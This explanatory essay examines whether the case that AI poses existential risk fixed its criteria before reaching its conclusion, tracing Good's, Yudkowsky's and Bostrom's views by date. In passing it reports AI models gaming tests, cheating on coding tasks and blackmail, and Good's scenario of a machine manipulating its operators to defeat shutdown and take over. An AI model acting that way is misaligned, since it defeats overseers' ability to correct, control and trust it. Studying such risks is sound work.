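# Whether the criteria for calling AI dangerous were fixed before or after the conclusion

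## The charge, and what it means to fix a criterion in advance

Some researchers and writers believe that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future in some other way. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk. Many who hold this belief welcome most other technologies, so they need a reason for treating AI as an exception. The reasons they give are criteria, meaning properties that they think make a technology dangerous, such as a machine's ability to improve itself.

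Critics think that people who call AI dangerous first concluded that it was deadly, then looked for criteria that would single it out, and then rewrote those criteria when the AI systems of the 2020s failed to match them. Dated documents can settle whether this happened. Whether a criterion is any worse for being chosen after the conclusion is a separate question of logic, and the answer isn't obvious.

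### The authors and the machines

I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a leading statistician. In a 1965 essay, he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. The usual word today is "superintelligence", which means a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one. He called the rapid rise in intelligence that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

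Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is a self-taught American writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has spent most of his career arguing that superintelligence would, by default, kill everyone. Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known academic version of the arguments. Each of the three revised his opinion of AI over the years, which makes the conclusion harder to date.

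Good's essay, Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's best-known early writing all came before the language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that most people now mean by "AI". A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it) that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's score. Nobody specifies line by line what the model should pursue, and the resulting model may pursue something other than what its makers or users want, which is called misalignment. A small example is a coding assistant that tampers with the tests so that its broken program appears to pass.

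### The charge of unfalsifiability

The sharpest statement of the charge is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay published in November by three founders of Mechanize, a company that works toward automating human jobs. They mention their stake in the matter at the start, where they say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. The essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky published the same year with his colleague Nate Soares. They chose the book because the people who warn about AI have no single agreed text, and this one comes closest.

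Yudkowsky and Soares claim that anything like present training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are stronger than humanity, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because engineers already use such methods, Barnett and colleagues expect the claim to imply something about existing systems. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they want some testable prediction about earlier and weaker systems, and they call a theory that offers none "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation anyone could make in time would count against it.

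Barnett and colleagues found that the book's central chapter contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and almost no empirical research. An online appendix does list six kinds of bad behaviour in real models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues think these are recognisably human vices and so don't support a theory of alien drives.

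Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its inner workings, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning hypothesis seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent.

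Barnett and colleagues end with a historical argument. Yudkowsky and Soares were making arguments about AI long before language models existed, but they did not foresee language models or how easily engineers would get systems as capable as today's to behave in a friendly way. Each time such evidence came in, Barnett and colleagues say, the two replied that their theory had been compatible with it all along. The result, in the critics' view, is a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact, never making clear predictions in advance".

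The cookie comparison seems weaker than it first appears. Everyone has met many coworkers, almost none of them poisoners, so an innocent explanation is far more likely from the start. No one has comparable experience with a superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about what to assume about one before any evidence arrives.

Barnett and colleagues also complain both that the theory is untestable and that the evidence contradicts it, and these complaints are in tension. They take the theory to predict, most naturally, that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they observe that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, do. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and on their evidence it was failing in November 2025. If it predicts nothing about present systems, harmless chatbots are no evidence against it. Both complaints can hold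 only if an early version of the theory made the prediction, the prediction failed, and its proponents then retreated to a version that makes none.

Barnett and colleagues don't document that sequence. They quote the 2025 book and its online material, but nothing Yudkowsky wrote before language models. They leave open whether he reinterpreted his old claims or whether those claims were always too vague to be proven wrong, because they think the result is the same. Perhaps it is for someone deciding how far to trust the next forecast. But an author who was equally vague in 2008 and 2025 is at fault for being vague, not for changing his criteria.

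A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where some commenters objected to the demand for empirical evidence itself. One argued that the dangerous behaviours may not appear, or may be trivially easy to suppress, until systems are very capable. If a person can already think up a strategy for deceiving a training process, a more capable machine might find it too, whether or not today's models can. This is a fair point. But if a theory predicts little sign of danger until systems are very capable, the lack of such signs today can't support it. The theory then has to rest on its premises, so it matters more how people arrived at them.

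### Three claims that can come apart

People tend to make the charge all at once. It contains at least three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- The criteria came after the conclusion.
- Those who use them did not apply them to other technologies.
- The criteria changed when language models arrived.

An everyday case shows how they differ. Suppose a father dislikes motorcycles and forbids his daughter to buy one, then looks up the accident figures and gives those as his reason. His reason came after his conclusion, but it may still be an excellent one. Now suppose he lets his son ride horses, and riding turns out to injure as many people per hour as motorcycling. He is guilty of special pleading, which means exempting a case from a rule one otherwise follows, without a reason that would apply to similar cases. That would be so even if he had studied the accident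 figures before forming an opinion about motorcycles. Finally, suppose a much safer motorcycle comes on the market and the father starts objecting to the noise instead. He has moved the goalposts, meaning that he changed a stated criterion or test after the evidence arrived, so that his conclusion still held.

Both definitions leave some cases out. An exemption is not special pleading if the reason for it also applies to similar cases, and people are not moving the goalposts if they revise a criterion because they learned something and accept whatever conclusion the new criterion supports. Anyone who makes either accusation has to show that it is not such a case.

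The claims also call for different evidence. To show that a criterion came after the conclusion, one needs the dates of both. To show special pleading, one needs to look at what the same people said about reactors or engineered viruses. To show that the goalposts moved, one needs two wordings of the same criterion, one from before the awkward observation and one from after it.

Barnett and colleagues press the claim about language models hardest. They come close to making the claim about other technologies when they point out that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by building, testing and correcting successive versions, and ask why AI should be the only one that gets a single chance. They offer little evidence about whether the criteria came before the conclusion beyond a comparison with theology, in which long chains of abstract reasoning serve a conclusion about the end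 of the world. That comparison doesn't show which came first.

### Criteria, tests, predictions and capability thresholds

Much of the quarrelling over whether somebody "changed the criteria" comes from using one word for four things. Self-improvement can illustrate them all.

A criterion names a property that makes a system dangerous and sets no date, as in "a machine that can improve itself is dangerous". A test is an observation, possible before any catastrophe, that shows whether a given system meets the criterion. One test would be to give an AI system the code and computing budget that produced it and see whether it builds a better successor without human help. A prediction is a claim about what people will observe, definite enough to turn out false, such as "some AI system will pass that test by the end of 2030". A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company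 or a law requires extra precautions. For example, a company might require itself to protect a model's files against theft by foreign governments once the model can do the work of one of its junior AI researchers.

Each of these can fail without the others failing. If no system has passed the test by 2031, the prediction was wrong, but the criterion has not changed, and a self-improving machine could be just as dangerous in 2040. If the company raises its threshold because a competitor has overtaken it, the company has loosened its rules, but Yudkowsky has changed nothing. A system that clearly fails the test gives no cause for alarm under that criterion, though it might under another. If nobody can describe a test for a criterion, the problem is more serious than any of these, because no result could ever show that a system lacks the property.

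### Why the order might matter

"Fixed in advance" can mean that an author stated a criterion before reaching the conclusion it supports, or before seeing the evidence by which others will judge it. Someone who decided in 2001 that AI was deadly and wrote down a criterion in 2005 meets only the second standard, since the language models on which the criterion would be tested were still more than a decade away.

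Philosophers of science have worked mostly on the second. They call it prediction when a theory entails an observation that nobody had made when the theory was constructed, and accommodation when the observation had already been made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the Victorians William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them any weight. As the encyclopedia's *William Whewell* explains, Whewell also wanted a hypothesis to account for cases of a different kind from those its author had in mind, and to become more coherent over time.

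In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave an explanation that still holds up well of why a hypothesis proposed before the data come in tends to be stronger. Someone who proposes it early usually has some ground for it other than the data, while someone who proposes it afterwards may have only the data. The extra ground gives the early hypothesis its strength, and timing only tends to go along with it, so a lucky guess gains nothing by coming first. Philosophers now call views like this weak predictivism, on which successful prediction matters as a sign of some other merit in a theory. Far fewer philosophers defend strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself.

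So what might early statement be a symptom of? The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people and a coin, in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One of them watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that toss 100 will come up heads. The other writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. They hold exactly the same theory about the 100 tosses. But the odds of guessing 99 tosses correctly are one in 2⁹⁹, roughly one in 600 billion billion billion, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method, and anyone would take her word on the last toss over his. The early statement is evidence about the method that produced the theory. (Marc Lange, another philosopher, noticed that the difference nearly vanishes if the 99 tosses simply alternate between tails and heads. Then the pattern is plain, and nobody needs the track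 record.)

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, located the trouble with accommodation in one specific vice. Real data contain errors. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every point on a graph, errors included, and will then do badly on the next point. Statisticians call this overfitting. One standard guard against it is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived in 1973:

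score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Adding a parameter never worsens the model's best fit, but the score subtracts one point for each parameter, so an extra one raises the score only if it improves the logarithm of the fit by more than one. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she begins. If both theories are available and anyone can compute their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if the theories or the methods behind them are hidden, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a guard against overfitting.

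Nobody can compute an Akaike score for a verbal argument about extinction, but the reason for penalizing adjustable parameters still applies. The claim "AI is dangerous because it can improve itself" might gain qualifications, so that the danger comes from AI improving itself *quickly*, *without human help*, and *beyond a level that no present system has reached*. Each qualification works like an adjustable parameter because it lets the criterion fit whatever people have observed so far without changing the verdict on AI. Some of the qualifications may be justified, and we can find out by asking what each one does besides preserving the verdict.

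The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos built his account of good and bad revision around that question. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members never give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they adjust when the facts don't fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a programme as progressive when each new version predicts some novel and unexpected fact, and as pseudoscientific to the extent that its new versions fail to do so. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, made a bad revision of this kind. When experiments established that some materials gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which explained the result but fitted nothing else known about matter.

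Lakatos would not object if Yudkowsky or Bostrom had merely restated a criterion for language models, because he expected a programme's protective belt to be adjusted. He would call the programme progressive if the restated criterion led people to expect some behaviour that nobody else expected, and the behaviour turned up. He would call it degenerating if the new criterion only explained why friendly chatbots did not count against the theory. But a prediction is novel only relative to a rival theory. Alan Musgrave proposed that an observation favours a theory when the best competing theory does not also lead people to expect it. Somebody who expects powerful, independent AI systems to stay harmless will agree with Yudkowsky about most of what happens before the final outcome, and observations they both expect cannot favour either view.

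Committing to a prediction early also carries a risk. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when a hypothesis is built to fit them than when it predicts them. Researchers who have announced a result in advance have a motive to make the data match it, which researchers who start from the data lack. The argument applies to anyone who has publicly predicted that AI systems will deceive their makers and then designs experiments to test this. Critics of such experiments already complain that the set-ups are artificial and coax out the behaviour.

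### Ten criteria and one verdict

In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) coined the acronym for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which he defined as presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had been held beforehand. By his definition, the wrong lies in misrepresenting when the hypothesis was formed. He suspected that the practice does psychology more harm than good but conceded that this was an open question.

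One of those problems appears in a study that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The study compared many early experiences (nursing, weaning, toilet training and so on) with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment at school, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to compare, some high correlations were likely even if early training had no effect.

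An author who tries many criteria for danger may well find one that singles out AI, even if none of them has any real bearing on danger. A criterion singles out AI if AI meets it and the technologies that the author welcomes do not. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an irrelevant criterion has a 20% chance of doing this by accident. An author who names one such criterion beforehand and then checks it has a 20% chance of an accidental success. If the author instead tries ten independent criteria and keeps whichever works, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%.

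Naming the criterion in advance greatly changes how much a success should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose that a criterion which tracks a real danger would single out AI 90% of the time, that one which doesn't would do so 20% of the time, and that the reader starts out 50% confident that the criteria track something real. If the author named one criterion beforehand and it singles out AI, that result is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the criteria are real, and the reader's confidence should rise to about 82%. If the author tried ten, at least one success is practically certain if the criteria are real and 89% likely if they aren't. The ratio is then only 1.12, and confidence should rise to about 53%. An author who reports the successful criterion and omits the other nine has therefore given the reader almost no evidence, but the reader can't tell this from the page.

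Readers can correct for this if they know how many criteria the author tried. If the author publishes all ten and eight of them single out AI, the chance of that happening by accident is below one in ten thousand, and the order in which anyone thought of them no longer matters. The calculation also assumes that the criteria are independent, but real criteria overlap. "It improves itself" and "it will soon be far beyond us" tend to succeed or fail together, so ten criteria might amount to three or four separate tries. With four tries, the chance that at least one singles out AI by accident would be 59% instead of 89%.

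Dates matter mainly because nobody kept a list of the criteria that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom considered and dropped. A criterion first published after its author came to believe AI was dangerous may have been found by searching for reasons to support that belief, but one published earlier cannot have been.

### When the order does not matter

The obvious reply is that an argument's validity doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without finding anything wrong with it, is the genetic fallacy. Mathematicians often feel sure of a theorem years before they can prove it, and nobody thinks the proof is worse for that. The same reasoning applies to the critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run a company whose work the warnings condemn, but that is no reason to think their essay is mistaken.

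Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, gives the most careful version of the reply. He imagines a researcher who has some students eat an apple every day for a week, measures many outcomes, and finds that the apple-eaters' mood has improved. Only then does she search the literature, where she finds an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples are rich in vitamin C. She writes up "apples improve mood" as her hypothesis and doesn't mention when she thought of it. Rubin argues that her readers can still judge the hypothesis properly. They can estimate how plausible it was from the vitamin research alone, which doesn't depend on her result, and then let her result raise or lower that estimate. Kerr had doubted that people who know a result can honestly reconstruct what they would have believed without it. Rubin answers that hindsight may distort a scientist's private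 hunches, but that others can inspect the published reasoning.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives an even simpler example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Someone averages the test scores of everyone in a class, then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data could hardly support it better.

The reply works when a reader can check the whole argument without relying on its author. It weakens as the reader can check less, either because the author chose the criterion from undisclosed candidates or because a premise is a judgement that no outsider can verify. The encyclopedia describes a similar defence of prediction from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own patches fit the rest of a theory, so it is useful for everyone else to know that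 a patch was needed. A companion piece to *The Costs of HARKing* repeats the old story of the Texan who fires at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and shows his friends what a good shot he is, which would not fool them if they knew he had painted the targets after firing.

Good's argument contains both an inference and an estimate. The inference is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work is better at designing machines. This follows regardless of when Good wrote it or how he felt about computers, so objecting to its timing is the genetic fallacy. The estimate is that each round of redesign would bring gains large enough to keep the process going. A person who already expects catastrophe may find this easier to believe than the evidence warrants, so timing is relevant evidence here, though not very strong evidence,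 and a direct measurement would outweigh it.

### Four questions for each criterion

Each criterion faces the same four questions.

1. Did its author state it early? The answer needs a document and a date, set against the author's conclusion and, separately, against the arrival of language models.
2. Is it general? Someone who had never heard of AI should be able to apply it to a reactor, a virus or a financial market and get a verdict. If the wording only makes sense for AI, it cannot explain why AI is the exception.
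3. Can anyone test it before a catastrophe? There should be an observation that would show a given system to lack the property, and people should be able to make that observation while they can still act on it.
4. Did its author keep it? Where the wording changed after language models appeared, the thing to look for is Lakatos's: whether the new wording led anyone to expect something new, or only protected the old verdict. An author gets little credit for keeping a criterion that fails the third question, since no observation could have forced a change.

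## When Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom concluded that AI was dangerous

Whether a criterion came before its author's conclusion depends on the date of the conclusion, and "AI is dangerous" is too loose a thought to have one. It could mean any of these:

- Superintelligence could destroy humanity.
- It probably will by default, meaning unless its makers take unusual care.
- People should slow or stop work on it.
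- The methods that produce today's language models lead to it.

A person can hold the mildest of these views for decades without holding the others. Anaesthetists know their drugs could kill a patient and still use them. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each wrote that superintelligence might wipe out humanity while they still wanted it built, preferably soon.

### Good, 1959 to 1998

Good first wrote about the danger after IBM hired him for a few weeks as a consultant, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture dated 2 June 1959, he described machines designing better machines until people no longer needed to work. He thought this would lead either to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was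 to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good had extermination in mind six years before he published the paper that made the idea famous, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He based it on talks that began in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and finished a first draft the following April.

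Good barely defends the paper's opening sentence. He comes closest in a passage on what such a machine would be worth. He took someone else's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", so the value might be hugely negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He thought people would never have to invent anything else after this machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

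James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about AI risk, noticed that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening sentence and this proviso. Good seems to be warning readers if the opening is missing, and seems enthusiastic if the proviso is. The New Statesman (2023) printed the opening but ended the later quotation just before the proviso.

Good wavered in his next statements, several of which lukeprog (2012) quotes in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. (The username belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded.) In 1970, Good wrote that machines might take over and that humans might become "redundant and ultimately extinct". He also explained that an off switch might not help, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots, and arrange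 for its opponents to be ridiculed and later imprisoned. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he wanted someone to start an association to do this. Yet in 1982 he was willing to consider building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems, including how to make a machine ethical.

Good reversed his position in 1998. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, that Good won an engineering society's Computer Pioneer Award that year and submitted a biographical note written in the third person. In it, Good recalled writing the 1965 opening "during the Cold War" and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition prevents us from stopping the machines from taking over, and he called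 us lemmings.

All of this rests on one note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, who he believed was perhaps the only other person who knew of it. The New Statesman quotes the same note, so it isn't independent evidence. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a long biography by the body that gave the award, doesn't mention any change of mind. Barrat also makes small mistakes. He places Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, where the biography has Hut 8, and he dates the IBM consultancy to 1960, a year after the printed lecture.

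Even so, the note is probably genuine. The IEEE Computer Society confirms that Good received the award in 1998, and Pendleton told Barrat about Good's change of mind before she went looking for the paper, so her memory is partly independent of it. The errors are in dates and buildings, which are easier to get wrong than a passage copied from a page. A 2005 Virginia Tech library record of the paper still begins with "survival", but libraries don't normally rewrite a paper when its author changes his mind.

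Good only *suspected* extinction, so readers should not treat the note as a firm conclusion. He now doubted that rival countries would hold back, but he had not found a flaw in his 1965 reasoning about machines. He did not call for anyone to stop, because he thought nobody could.

### The exchange of 6 December 1998

In 1998, the year of Good's note, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing on a mailing list about what they called the Singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. Bostrom was 25 and Yudkowsky was 19. Yudkowsky (1998) copied Bostrom's message into his reply, so we have both sides of the exchange.

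Yudkowsky had argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings will be bound by the reasoning that shows it. If morality turned out not to bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

Bostrom answered, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He allowed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but this didn't settle whether it would be motivated to act accordingly. He therefore wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

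Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". The builders might choose the wrong values, or two values might conflict and the AI might remove the source of the conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human". An overly rigid definition could leave people alive for billions of years, forbidden to transfer their minds to computers or even to relieve their own boredom, and he said he would prefer a quick death. He also worried that errors in the first formulation might grow instead of cancelling out, making the machine more insane as it became more intelligent. He argued that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of answers.

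Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about delay. Bostrom granted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but he wanted as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky thought delay was always harmful, and that circumstances could change only how harmful. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck, and said the most people could do was get run over trying to slow it down. When Bostrom said we would want superintelligences to be kind to us whether or not that was moral, Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

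Much of Yudkowsky's later pessimism is already in this email. He thought that people would write down the wrong values, that small mistakes might grow as the machine became more intelligent, and that the result could be worse than death. He was still optimistic because of one further premise, that a mind left free to look for the right answers would find them and act on them. Bostrom had just challenged that premise with the example of clever, wicked people. Without it, the email is an argument against building the machine, at least until somebody knows how to give it the right values.

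### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky did not drop the premise quickly. On 21 October 1999, a correspondent named Xiaoguang Li doubted that creating a superintelligence would improve humanity's chances of survival. Li thought it more than 99% likely that humans would be insignificant to it, perhaps less significant than virus particles are to us. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, replied that he didn't know, and that he "wouldn't put the probability at lower than 10%, or higher than 60%". It is unclear whether he meant the chance that humanity survives, which would put the chance that it doesn't at between 40% and 90%, or the chance that humans are insignificant to the machine. On either reading he saw a serious chance of disaster and still wanted to go ahead. "We can't slow down," he wrote, because technologies like AI would keep getting easier until one person could build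 them alone.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, which he then considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He called for an AI industry, an open-source design and a nonprofit institute to support the work. He also told supporters to be prepared to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed, and mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

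Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument he had used to persuade himself in 1997. He reasoned that if life had no meaning, every outcome would be equally good and nothing anyone did would matter, so that possibility could be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as though life had a meaning. Humans had failed to discover it, so they needed a superintelligence to discover it for them. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was.

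In the same post he warns that memory is fallible and says that rereading his old work would be too painful, so the old texts are a useful check on his account. They confirm that he was in a hurry, feared nanotechnology and believed a superintelligence would be moral. They don't quite confirm that he was as confident as he remembers. As he remembers it, his 1997 argument ruled out the danger by logic, but in 1998 and 1999 he was calling the danger a real problem and giving odds. He may have become less sure in the meantime, or he may remember himself as more foolish than he was, since the posts use his younger self as a lesson in how not to think.

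The change took several years. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another post in the series, he writes that he began working full-time in 2000 on how to give an AI a morality. That year he also co-founded the institute that his plan had called for. He then added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of it was obsolete because a small private team might now manage the job with fewer resources. The note, which was on the plan's page when he last modified it in April 2001, doesn't mention danger. Later in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for an AI that would be benevolent and stay that way. This was much closer to Bostrom's 1998 proposal than to Yudkowsky's own reply. By then he had evidently stopped trusting intelligence to supply an AI's morality, but he still meant to build one.

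The decision to stop came next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes realising that he had to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet", after six years of carefully avoiding any change to his plans. A reader who commented on the post dates this to late 2002, which fits, since Yudkowsky published his first essay on the Singularity in 1996. The same reader found a piece Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, but could not tell whether it came before or after the realisation. In it he says that he would like to see organisations pursue the enhancement of human intelligence, and offers them all his ideas if anyone will put up at least a hundred million dollars a year. He still felt he had a deadline, writing that since nobody was paying attention, his institute worked on AI, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". (Moore's law is the observation that the number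 of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

By 2008 Yudkowsky had lost some of it, at least where his own project was concerned. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who solves safety before building a powerful AI is unlikely to be the first to build one. Yudkowsky replied that he had worked out a handful of basic problems, that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those, and that the problems "look like automatic killers to me". He complained that these people always say someone else will take the prize if you delay, which was close to what he had said himself in 1999.

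Yudkowsky's public position hardened again in the 2020s. In a post dated April Fools' Day 2022 but evidently serious, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should try to die with more dignity. That June, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the hardware was everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. Yet in *Time* in March 2023, he called for that decision. He had once planned to move to Australia to evade regulation, but he now wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) repeats the demand for an international halt.

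Yudkowsky ties the danger most directly to language models in the 2025 book. Its warning about present training methods applies if anyone uses them to build a superintelligence, and doesn't commit him to the claim that making language models larger will produce one.

### Bostrom, 2002 to 2026

Bostrom's opinions changed less than Yudkowsky's. His 1998 message already implied that a superintelligence might threaten human survival, since he wanted to build a concern for human survival into it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. He also considered it desirable there to get superintelligence early, because it would help against many other threats and people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later anyway.

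*Superintelligence* (2014) was much gloomier. Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence, and he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. "Plausible" is weaker than "probable", and he didn't estimate the probability. He also didn't ask for a halt, because he expected somebody to build the machine eventually. He mainly wanted research on controlling it to get ahead of research on making it.

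In 2025 he proposed a way of governing the development of advanced AI in which investors all over the world could buy shares in the companies doing it, which takes for granted that they will go on doing it. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes up the question of when. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, the condition being old age and disease. In the simplest version of the calculation, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, then building it lengthens the average life whenever

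(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. Bostrom goes on to add the prospect that research will make the machine safer over time, along with other complications. For many assumptions, the best course is then to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and pause briefly before using it in full.

The paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive, so it isn't Bostrom's final verdict. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will accept far less risk. But Bostrom, who made the best-known academic case for fearing superintelligence, has not concluded from it that AI work should stop.

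### The dates side by side

The table gives the earliest of these texts in which each man stated each conclusion. An empty cell means that he didn't state it in any of them.

| | Could destroy humanity | Probably will by default | Work should slow or stop | Language-model methods lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 lecture | 1998, as a suspicion, in the note that Barrat published | | |
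| Yudkowsky | 1998 email, as a possibility; 1999 email, with odds | 2008, of other builders' designs | About 2002 for his own project, as he recalled in 2008; 2023 for everyone | 2025, only as a conditional |
| Bostrom | 1998, by implication, as quoted by Yudkowsky; 2002 outright | 2014, as "plausible" | 2026, only a brief pause near the end | |

An author may reach a conclusion before he writes it down, so a text gives only the latest possible date for it. Yudkowsky probably came to see disaster as the default outcome some years before 2008. Pendleton's memory suggests that Good had told someone about his change of mind as well as writing it down.

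Good's row has no entry for language models because he died in 2009, but his 1965 paper describes a machine with some similar features. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, would learn by positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and would be very good with language. He drew no conclusion about danger from these features.

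Critics can't say that Good in 1965 or Yudkowsky in 1998 chose criteria to support a belief that disaster was likely, because neither yet held that belief, though both already thought disaster possible. Criteria that first appear in Bostrom's 2014 book or in Yudkowsky's writing after 2002 are open to that charge, because by then the author may have been looking for support. Even so, any criteria written by 2014 were fixed years before ChatGPT, and therefore before the evidence from language models came in.

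### Did the argument move the conclusion?

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably didn't start with the verdict that AI is deadly and then look for reasons, since each had spent years urging people to hurry up and build it. Yudkowsky's case is the most striking. He had planned his life around creating a superintelligence and had helped found an institute to do it, so he had a lot to lose by deciding that it would kill everyone. We can also identify the premise he gave up, because Bostrom had already attacked it in writing. Argument seems to have changed Yudkowsky's mind, though it took about four years.

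One could argue that the conclusion was available long before Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom reached it. The timeline by lukeprog begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who expected machines to become our superiors and wanted people to destroy every one of them. It then lists *R.U.R.*, a Czech play of 1921 in which robots exterminate humanity. Good knew such stories and wrote that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But if he and Yudkowsky got their conclusion from fiction, they were slow to accept it. The timeline also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence and that we must rush toward them anyway, because a civilisation without them would eventually fall to a virus or an asteroid. Good, Bostrom and the young Yudkowsky all held similar views.

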